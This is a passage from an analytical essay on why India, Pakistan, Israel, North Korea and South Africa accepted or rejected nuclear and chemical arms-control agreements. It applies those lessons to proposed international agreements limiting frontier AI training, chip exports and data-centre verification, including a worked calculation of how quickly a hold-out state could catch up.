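Mukherjee's theory of status can explain the change. In LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he says that rising powers judge an institution by its openness and procedural fairness. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of the leaders. The UN Security Council is closed because no country can become a new permanent member with a veto, while the International Monetary Fund is more open because votes follow economic weight. By this standard the NPT is closed, since it recognizes only countries that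 tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The export-control groups are unequal but open, because an outsider that meets their conditions can get a vote.

Openness fits India's record better than equality does. It explains less about Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which were willing to join a closed treaty. But Mukherjee's theory is about rising powers, and those three had no prospect of becoming great powers.

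### Rivalry

The rivalry claim fits 11 of the 14 decisions, more than twice as many as any other claim. It also explains why Pakistan opposes a cut-off in fissile material production but supports a ban on autonomous weapons, since the cut-off would preserve India's lead and the ban would limit it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists gaining an advantage as one of three purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and says governments have often pursued several at once.

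Two decisions go against the claim. None of Israel's neighbours had a nuclear lead that the NPT would have made permanent, but Israel refused the treaty to protect its own lead. North Korea joined under Soviet pressure although the treaty recognised the United States, its main enemy, as a nuclear power.

The claim's good score also comes partly from its looseness. A government with two rivals can nearly always point to one of them. India cites China when an agreement would limit India to Pakistan's level, but the claim would also fit if India cited Pakistan. A stricter version would require naming the rival before the government decides.

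The First Committee's November 2026 vote on regional control of conventional arms allows something close to that test. The resolution, from Pakistan and Belarus, passed 180 to 2, with only India and Israel opposed. It says that states with larger armed forces have a "special responsibility" to promote regional agreements, which in South Asia means India. Mint reports that India also voted separately against a paragraph that mentioned proposals for conventional arms control in South Asia.

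India's delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, said that preserving a balance within a region "appears unrealistic". A balance between India and Pakistan would limit India to the level of a smaller neighbour and place no limit on China. Bedi also complained that the resolution would ask the UN Disarmament Commission for principles for regional agreements, although the commission had already agreed on guidelines on such subjects in 1993, 1999 and 2017.

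The complaint about duplication is fair, but wasted committee time is unlikely to explain why India stood almost alone against 180 other governments. India also did not vote against two other Pakistani resolutions, which suggests that it objected mainly to the idea of balance and was not simply opposing whatever Pakistan wrote. According to Arab News, the committee adopted one of these, on building confidence between neighbours, without a vote. The other, on protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear threats, passed by 122 to 0.

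The vote therefore supports the claim about rivalry and extends it. India has more conventional forces than Pakistan, and it rejected a text that might reduce that lead and that ignored China's lead over India. Israel, the other opponent, is also stronger than most of its neighbours. But the resolution is not binding, so opposing it had few consequences, and a vote on a treaty would be better evidence.

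### Denial and access

Two decisions contradict the claim about denial and access. India rejected the NPT even though the treaty promised its members peaceful nuclear technology, and Israel has accepted limits on its chemical trade for decades. Neither country had much need for what was offered at the time. India, for example, was already getting reactors without joining.

The best evidence on denial comes from other countries. In *The smiling Buddha effect*, O'Mahoney (2020) used declassified documents to study why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the NPT soon after India's 1974 test. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered "no arm twisting" of other governments over the treaty. Henry Kissinger had even secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, because doubt about Japan's intentions would worry China.

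India's test reversed this policy. American officials led Italy and Japan to believe that their supply of enriched uranium depended on ratifying the NPT. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified within about two years. O'Mahoney considers the threats crucial, though not the only cause.

The same suppliers threatened to cut off nuclear fuel to four countries in the same decade, and three of them complied. The outcomes probably differed because India would have had to give up more than the others. Italy, Japan and South Korea had no nuclear weapons and were under American protection, so they could keep their fuel by signing a treaty they found acceptable. India would have had to open its weapons plants to inspection and face China without a security guarantee. Denying supplies seems to bring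 in states that can comply without giving up much, and to make other states more resistant. Because all three states that complied had a powerful ally, we can't tell from their cases how well the threat would have worked without one.

O'Mahoney cites an earlier statistical study in which Matthew Fuhrmann found that NPT members were no more likely than non-members, and perhaps less likely, to receive civil nuclear help. Suppliers as a group therefore did not reward membership consistently, even if Canada did.

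Offers of access have had mixed results too. Patil and Vishwanathan mention that the United States tried to bring India into the Nuclear Suppliers Group as early as June 1977, while the group's restrictions were still hurting India. India stayed out for almost 40 years and applied only after the group had given it fuel without requiring it to disarm. India stayed in Pax Silica after the June 2026 cut-off, perhaps because no other group offered it anything better.

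### Inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the most exact version of the claim about inspection. Two rivals that both arm could agree to stop and be equally safe for less money, but states rarely make such agreements. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could catch cheating if a state let them go everywhere, and ask why states refuse.

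Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. If the watching state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal instead of returning to an arms race or war. G is how much better off a cheating side is with a new weapon than if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left-hand side is the most that a cheating side can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection raises the left-hand side, while a faster or more decisive weapon raises the right.

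Letting inspectors in increases τ, but the inspectors may also learn where to aim in a war or whom to recruit for a coup. A deal with inspections must therefore meet a second condition: the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so no deal is possible if the minimum is higher.

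Coe and Vaynman use Iraq in the 1990s as an example. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction looked like guilt and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without entering a base. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examine, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. But they chose these three settings, so the figure shows how much the problem matters, not how often it decides the outcome.

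The model fits Israel well. Inspectors at Dimona would expose the secret that Israel's whole policy depends on, and Israel has stayed out of both treaties that could bring them there. South Africa gave inspectors full access only after it had dismantled its bombs, and India's 2006 separation plan kept inspectors out of its weapons plants.

The two decisions that count against the claim both concern the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets India and Pakistan demand challenge inspections of each other. In practice the two countries risked less than this suggests, because members have been reluctant to use that right. North Korea is harder to classify, because in 1992 it may have underestimated what inspectors could find.

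The model does not fully explain Pakistan's veto of the cut-off. Coe and Vaynman use a ban on producing fissile material as an example of a limit that is fairly easy to inspect, because the plants are large, few and slow. They would expect more difficulty where the armed forces run the plants, as in Pakistan. But Pakistan mainly objects to what the cut-off would freeze, and it asks for a broader treaty that would cover existing stocks and need more inspection.

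In the model, a state that gives up arming receives concessions in return, and some bargain always exists if inspection carries no military risk. Other governments could in principle offer Pakistan something for accepting a fissile material cut-off, such as a nuclear trade waiver like India's. They have made no such offer, and Pakistan might refuse one.

Civil uses complicate inspection further. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civil ones. India's civil plutonium is one example.

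### Securing the weapon first

Across all the cases, the claim about capability fits four decisions and fails on six. It seems persuasive because of India, which rejected the test ban in 1996, tested in 1998 and then discussed signing it. India also joined the export-control groups as an established nuclear power.

Three of the cases that don't fit the claim are states that accepted a ban without keeping the weapon. North Korea joined the NPT before it had a bomb, South Africa destroyed its bombs, and India destroyed its mustard gas. Explaining India's choice by saying it no longer needed chemical weapons would replace the claim with a different one, that states give up what they can spare.

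The fourth and fifth failures involve Pakistan. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons although its programme is behind India's, and its objections to a cut-off in fissile material production have hardened while its stocks of that material have grown. The sixth is India's abstention in the vote on anti-satellite missile tests, when it had tested successfully but was behind China.

These cases suggest that governments judge whether they have enough capability by comparing themselves with a rival. If so, the point at which a government's "capability is secure" may never come while its rival keeps building. Even India's move towards the test ban failed. Patil and Vishwanathan report that India was to sign the ban as part of a deal discussed over 14 rounds of talks with the United States, but that domestic opposition prevented it from signing.

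### Status and politics at home

India's desire for status explains some decisions that material interest does not, such as its 2016 application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was likely to bring little extra trade. Domestic politics helps explain why no later Indian leader signed the test ban.

Two decisions contradict the claim. Israel has given up any recognition as a nuclear power by staying silent about its weapons. Pakistan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention even though India's broken promise would have made refusal easy to defend at home.

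The claim's larger weakness is that half of its scores remain open. Analysts can nearly always find a domestic audience that liked a decision, but without internal papers they cannot show that this audience influenced it. Good documents exist for India's 1968 decision but for few others in the table.

Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that domestic uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control between enemies. South Africa fits, since it disarmed after a new president took office. But a change of leader does not always lead to arms control. India had three governments in 1996, and the last still rejected the test ban.

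### What larger samples show

Statistical studies can test these explanations on many more states. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, analysed how quickly up to 157 countries ratified the NPT, leaving out the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In any given year, a state in an enduring rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar state without one. Verdier counted two states as enduring rivals if they had at least six military disputes over 20 years. A formal defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union made ratification 71 per cent more likely, except among members of the Rio Pact, the American alliance with Latin America. Those members ratified more slowly, as did richer and more populous states.

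These results support the rivalry claim. They also show, more clearly than the 14 decisions do, that outside protection can offset a rivalry. India sought a security guarantee in 1967 but did not get a credible one. Verdier also links North Korea's faster nuclear work to the declining value of Soviet protection in the late 1980s. The study cannot test the claim about unequal rules, because every country in the sample faced the same terms.

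Verdier argues that the superpowers sorted states by how hard it would be to bring them in. The treaty alone was enough for the easiest states, others received guarantees or threats, and the superpowers excluded and punished the hardest. This describes the 1970s better than later years, because in 2008 the United States led the effort to give India access to nuclear trade without joining the treaty.

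In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li found that, among the 109 states that could join a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify the treaty. But states that expected future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify. They may value the promises that nuclear powers make to such zones, so a dangerous rival may not always keep a state out.

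Scholars disagree about why the other states join. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues that states join the NPT when it appears to work, judging by its membership, inspections and record of enforcement, and that this explains the pattern better than American pressure. Verdier found no clear sign that a growing membership attracted more members. In a talk advertised by the Belfer Center, Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued that sympathy with American leadership explains why some NPT members accept later agreements that others do not. Kaplow and Gibbons may both be right, since they explain different decisions.

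*State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow 2014) examines compliance among NPT members from 1968 to 2010, again excluding the five nuclear powers. In its simpler models, each one-member increase over three years in the number of members with a weapons programme roughly doubled the odds that a given member had one too. Members were less likely to have a programme when a larger share of states had accepted full inspections. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the book that developed this work, reports the same pattern.

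Kaplow argues that states keep a promise when they expect others to keep it. This is plausible, but violations could also cluster because of a shared cause, such as a regional war or a supplier willing to sell to several buyers. The data also exclude India, Pakistan and Israel because they never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so North Korea is the only one of the four nuclear-armed hold-outs that can appear in them.

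Another chapter of the book, *Enforcement*, finds that violators face less severe punishment the more nuclear agreements they have joined. North Korea fits this finding poorly, because it had joined few agreements, yet the Security Council imposed no sanctions on it for leaving the NPT in 2003.

The evidence is mixed on whether the NPT itself restrains its members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's summary of 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no link. O'Mahoney cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's own 2016 study among the evidence that the treaty has worked. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to join, so members would proliferate less than non-members even if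 the treaty had no effect.

### How far the comparison can go

Six of the 14 decisions are India's and four are Pakistan's. New evidence that India's leaders cared mainly about prestige would change several scores at once. The other three states account for only four decisions, and one of them, South Africa, had unusually favourable conditions for disarming.

The decisions are also linked. China's bomb influenced India's choice to stay out of the NPT in 1968, and Pakistan stayed out because India did. Pakistan also joined the chemical convention after India did. Counting the Indian and Pakistani decisions separately therefore partly double-counts them, and the fourteen decisions are much weaker evidence for the rivalry claim than fourteen independent ones would be.

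All five states also built nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to states that considered the bomb and gave it up early. Evidence on Italy, Japan and South Korea partly fills that gap, and it makes denial look more effective than the five states' record does.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. In September 1996, India made opposite decisions on the chemical convention and the test ban. It had the same government, rivals and voters in both cases, so the most likely cause is the difference in how much it valued each weapon. But this is only one pair of decisions, and the test ban's clause naming India may also have contributed.

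## What the record implies for an agreement on frontier AI

No binding agreement limits the development of frontier AI, but researchers have drafted several. Most drafts would make India, Pakistan and Israel choose, as they had to in 1968, between accepting rules that larger powers wrote and losing access to a technology. The three states' past decisions give some idea of which terms they would accept.

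### The main proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards for the largest training runs, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, members could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. The scheme needs few active members at first, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chip supply chain. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. To keep importing chips, India, Pakistan and Israel would have to regulate their largest training runs and let the agency monitor big data centres.

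The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, wants much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations in total), which some published models have already exceeded, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored site. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and other powerful states might join it later.

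MIRI's proposed agreement would attract other states by offering them access to members' computing clusters for approved uses, and would help poorer members with the costs of monitoring. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and face trade restrictions. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar sequence, in which the United States, China and the chip-making countries agree first and others must join or lose high-end hardware.

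In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that a cap on training last for a fixed term. After that, a new organisation, set up at the start of the term, would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. Finke assumes that China and the NATO states have signed and that some weaker states have not. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. If a non-member obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap, members could leave in time to stay ahead. This gives non-members unusual leverage, since one large data centre in India could end the agreement for everyone.

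Middle powers could also start an agreement without the superpowers. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes one that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so it could nearly meet the population condition by itself. But members would have to penalise any country that pursued superintelligence, including the United States, and India has not signed even the voluntary Call for Control.

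These plans would affect the three states differently. India imports its advanced chips and relies heavily on American models, so it has the most to lose by staying out. Pakistan has few chips to lose, and could turn to China if China were not a party. Israel's main objection would probably be to inspection, because a rule for all large data centres would also cover any that its armed forces use.

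### A cut-off date or one rule for all

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to a study Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and rivals would see an AI agreement the same way if it locked in one country's lead.

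MIRI's draft treaty would have an effect similar to that of a cut-off date, although it doesn't set one. It would let countries keep using existing models but ban new ones of the same size, so an Indian company could not train a model as large as those American companies already sell. Belfield concedes that critics could accuse the chip agreement, like the NPT, of dividing states unfairly.

The strictest rule that treats all states equally would follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and make every state delete its models above the limit. The United States and China would almost certainly refuse. A more realistic version would apply the same licensing and inspection to every model above the limit, regardless of who trained it or when. The leading states would lose some secrecy but keep their models.

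Equal rules would remove one of India's strongest public objections, but its refusal to join the test ban suggests that they would not be enough to make it sign an AI agreement. India would also need either to believe that the agreement would not make China's lead permanent or to get something valuable in return.

### Access in exchange for inspection

The most obvious offer is access to chips and models. Chips allow a more gradual exchange than the 2008 nuclear deal, which gave India nearly everything at once. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation soon makes the last uncompetitive, so suppliers could renew access as inspections continued.

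After the cut-off of June 2026, India would probably ask for guaranteed access, as it once did for reactor fuel. An AI agreement could meet that demand by publishing the grounds for cutting off access and requiring a vote of its members. The United States would then have to give up its power to cut off a partner on its own, and it may value that power more than India's membership.

Offering older models would be a smaller concession. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical deal in which China monitors a slowdown in American AI development and perhaps gets the previous generation of American models. The same offer would be worth less to India, which can already download Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best.

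Inspection may be easier for AI than for some weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on data centres within a few years. They would install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check computations without revealing their content. Belfield describes a simpler method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. The test does not reveal what a chip is computing, but a late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run.

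Such methods could limit how much inspectors learn that would be useful in a war, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. India and Israel would still probably ask to exclude military sites, as India did in its 2006 separation plan. Excluding them would be a bigger concession in an AI agreement, since a military data centre can train a general-purpose model just as well as a civil one. Monitoring only the size and activity of military data centres might be an acceptable compromise. Rules for AI inside weapons would be much harder to verify, so a frontier agreement has a better chance if it leaves them to the talks in Geneva.

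### Admission, entry into force and voting

Admitting India before Pakistan would be quicker, because India is better prepared. But India could then keep Pakistan out, as it could have done in the Nuclear Suppliers Group if it had been admitted there first. Pakistan followed India into the Chemical Weapons Convention within 14 months, and no member could have stopped it. An AI agreement could likewise publish its criteria before admitting anyone, then admit any state that met them. India could join without waiting for Pakistan, but it could not keep Pakistan out.

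Requiring named hold-outs to ratify an agreement before it takes effect is risky. The test ban did this and gave India a veto it had not asked for. A limit on frontier AI would fail without the United States and China, so naming those two would give them no power they don't already have. For other countries, it would be safer to require a number of ratifications or a share of world output, though the agreement could then take effect without India. The chemical convention dealt with this problem by waiting three years after it took effect to tighten its limits on trade with non-members, which gave outsiders time to join.

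The consensus rule suits AI badly because the technology changes quickly. Wasil and colleagues note that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. Under MIRI's proposal, a technical body could change the training limits immediately if delay was dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected. This would prevent deadlock, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the council, so India would have to obey changes it could not stop.

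A board like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency might be more acceptable. Wasil and colleagues report that 13 of the IAEA board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and that members elect the other 22. If an AI board allocated seats by current AI capability, India could earn one as its industry grew, whereas it can do nothing to change its status under the NPT. The great powers would dislike being outvoted on matters affecting their own security. But losing a vote does not always drive a state out, since India and Russia stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention after losing the 2018 vote on investigating chemical attacks.

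### A seat in the drafting

Indian officials want a part in writing the rules, but it is less clear that India would then accept them. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, thinks India wants to shape AI norms "without committing to a binding global regime" (ISAS 2026). Ballawar is more sympathetic, and attributes India's abstention on AI in nuclear command to a wish for inclusive talks and equal duties.

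Having a seat in negotiations has not determined whether India joins an agreement. It took part in the talks on the NPT and the test ban but rejected both treaties, yet it signed the Artemis Accords, which it had no part in drafting. In talks on frontier AI, a seat would matter most while important terms were still open, such as the definition of a reportable incident or the level of a training limit. India could help draft these terms in technical working groups without having a veto over the treaty.

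Prestige alone is a poor substitute for such work. The Indian scientist Homi Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on peaceful nuclear energy, but India was isolated in nuclear matters by the mid-1970s, according to The Indian Express' *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*. The article argues that only countries with their own technical capacity can shape the rules. India has also given up a say in one set of talks by staying out of China's WAICO, which had 29 participating countries by July 2026, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026).

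### A worked example: a training limit with an exemption

Suppose an agreement bans training above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure a 2023 American executive order used to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. Suppose it also exempts states whose companies crossed that level before the agreement took effect, and that these include the United States and China but not India or Pakistan.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 29,000 of them would reach the limit in 100 days. A hold-out with fewer chips could reach the same capability later, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed. If L is the limit, H is the largest training run the hold-out can manage, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the delay in years is

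t = log(L/H) / log(r).

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 for r, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate of about 20, with a range of 2 to 200. The table shows the delay in years at four of these rates.

| Hold-out's largest run | H100s needed for 100 days | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 50 |
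|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

At Epoch AI's central estimate, a state with a hundredth of the chips needed for the prohibited capability would reach it in two years. It would still be behind the exempt states if they kept improving their models, but it would have the capability the agreement was meant to contain.

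The delay could be longer. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better data, some of it produced by stronger models that a hold-out might not have. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. One study that Epoch AI discusses implies progress by a factor of only 2.23 a year at 10²³ FLOP, so each factor of ten would take almost three years. An agreement that restricted research, as MIRI proposes, might slow progress further. The delay could also be shorter, because the table assumes that the hold-out never buys another chip.

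India would have four main options.

- **Cross the limit before the agreement takes effect.** Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 29,000 would cost around $900 million. That is most of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, but within a large government's means. Some Indian strategists already think that a country should test a weapon before others ban it, and the exemption would reward the same approach to AI.
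- **Join without an exemption.** India would keep its access to chips and would not have to give up any existing model. But it would accept a permanently lower rank than China, the same objection it had to the NPT.
- **Stay out and train smaller models.** With 2,900 chips, India could reach the prohibited capability in about a year at the central estimate. It would lose new chips and perhaps American models, which would hurt its companies much sooner.
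- **Stay out and wait for a special exception.** India waited 34 years for the nuclear waiver. In AI it might expect a quicker offer, because the others would have only a year or two before its absence mattered.

India would probably try for an exception first, because it has obtained one before. It would have more reason to cross the limit early if the negotiations were slow and the cut-off date were known in advance. If the same licensing rule applied to everyone, India would gain nothing by crossing early.

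Pakistan's choice would depend largely on India's. If the limit bound India, Pakistan could join without giving up much and see its rival restrained, which is also its aim in seeking a ban on autonomous weapons. If India got an exemption, Pakistan would probably demand one too and ask China for chips. China might claim that earlier contracts allowed the sales, as it did with reactors. Pakistan could afford to stay out, because 290 H100s would cost only about $9 million, though it might lack the engineers and data to use them well.

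Members would also have to keep lowering the limit to block the same capability. If the compute needed for that capability falls at Epoch AI's central rate, the limit would have to drop to 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 10²⁴ after two. Each reduction would affect developers in more countries, few of them exempt, so an agreement that began with two governments would soon need the cooperation of many others.

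### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

The example assumes that a hold-out has to train its own model, but it could copy an existing one, whereas plutonium cannot be copied. The Indian Express' *On AI, the US and China have an outdated arms race mindset* argues that models spread too easily for non-proliferation to work, and that India should rely on open-weight models because no government can switch them off. A chip agreement could slow the training of new models, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded. The agreement would work only if the leading states also controlled the release of their most dangerous models.

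Chips fit the nuclear comparison better. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Controlling AI chips may therefore be easier than controlling nuclear equipment, at least until China or another country can make equally good ones.

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) notes that states have rarely accepted binding controls on information technology, and therefore doubts that they will accept them on advanced AI. Cyber weapons, for example, are subject only to voluntary norms. However, frontier training differs from most software because it needs large, visible data centres. Dumbacher also counts autonomous weapons among the physical technologies that states have been more willing to control, but lists only a political declaration on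 them.

Another difference is that governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies develop the leading AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for this, since its inspectors regularly visit private factories. The most important AI companies are American and Chinese, so their governments can regulate them without India's consent. India could still matter as a large market and a place to build data centres.

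India, Pakistan and Israel also have no leading models of their own. In this respect, India's position is closer to that of Italy or Japan in the 1970s, which could keep their foreign nuclear fuel without giving up much, than to its own in 1968. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that full self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most countries. India may therefore be easier to bring into an AI agreement than into the NPT. But it may see more at stake than Italy or Japan did, because China is a leading AI power and India has no ally committed to defending it.

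Nuclear weapons also limit how far others can force these states to comply. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, states could carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. Such an attack on India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea could start a nuclear war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines the related argument that great powers will attack rivals' data centres to stop them from building superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on such threats.

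North Korea and Iran, which MIRI cites as examples of how the world can treat countries that defy its rules, are poor evidence that coercion would work against a nuclear-armed hold-out. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal, and the United States and Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to deter them. Against nuclear-armed states, the realistic penalties are refusing to sell chips and restricting trade. India withstood similar penalties for decades, although they reduced its electricity supply and caused delays.

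### Do only the United States and China matter at first?

Many proposals begin with the United States and China because those countries have nearly all the frontier developers. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen laboratories at the frontier, all in the two countries. Two governments can also agree faster than twenty. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation despite their rivalry. If the United States and China keep racing, India's signature on an agreement will make little difference.

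But the United States and China may not be ready for an agreement of this kind. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating their current dialogue as an arms-control negotiation, and considers even agreed red lines too ambitious for the dialogue's next phase. A study that Hatz cites argues that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were both vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. It finds no similar shared understanding about AI yet.

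An agreement between only the United States and China would also not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give China about six months to catch up, and that a US–China halt without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. That is close to the central estimates in the worked example. If the two governments don't consult India until then, they may have to offer it a special exception, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 2008.

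The United States and China could therefore negotiate the first limits between themselves, but publish the terms on which other countries could join at the same time. India would then know what it had to do to join and what it would get in return. Washington and Beijing would have less freedom to change the terms later, but they would avoid repeating the Nuclear Suppliers Group's quarrel over membership criteria.

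Recommendations differ on how middle powers should influence the United States and China. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* urges them to keep trying to draw both countries into safety talks. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting left behind* advises democracies with influence over AI to bargain with the United States, which needs their help against China. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan pool their talent and computing power and threaten to switch to open-weight models. That threat is less credible because India's open-weight alternatives come mainly from China, and Washington could still offer each partner a separate deal.

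### Could middle powers act as trusted verifiers?

The United States and China may not trust each other's inspectors. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that this gives middle powers an opportunity. Outsiders cannot fully understand an advanced model by examining it, so governments depend on audits, certificates and test procedures. A technically able country with good relations with both sides could provide these. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that India's strength is translating between the rules and priorities of different groups of countries.

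India is better suited to that diplomatic role than to inspection. It has many skilled engineers, but its membership in Pax Silica and its border dispute with China would make it hard for Beijing to trust Indian inspectors. India also has little experience with safety testing, and Tran's paper gives no example of India verifying an AI agreement between the great powers.

Singapore has a stronger reputation for auditing, though it too belongs to Pax Silica. South Africa has joined WAICO and the Call for Control, and its openness about its dismantled bombs gives it credibility on disarmament. However, it has no frontier developers to recruit inspectors from. A mixed team could combine these countries' strengths. Each great power could reject individual inspectors but not the inspection itself.

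Inspectors from a middle power could also learn secrets that would help their own country's AI industry. The trusted data centre in *Verification for International AI Governance* would reduce that risk by giving inspectors the result of a check without the underlying data. The United States and China might then need middle powers mainly to confirm that nobody had tampered with the equipment, a smaller job that more countries could do. India would be a more convincing candidate for this job if it first opened its own large data centres to the same checks, without the right of refusal it wrote into its law on chemical inspections.
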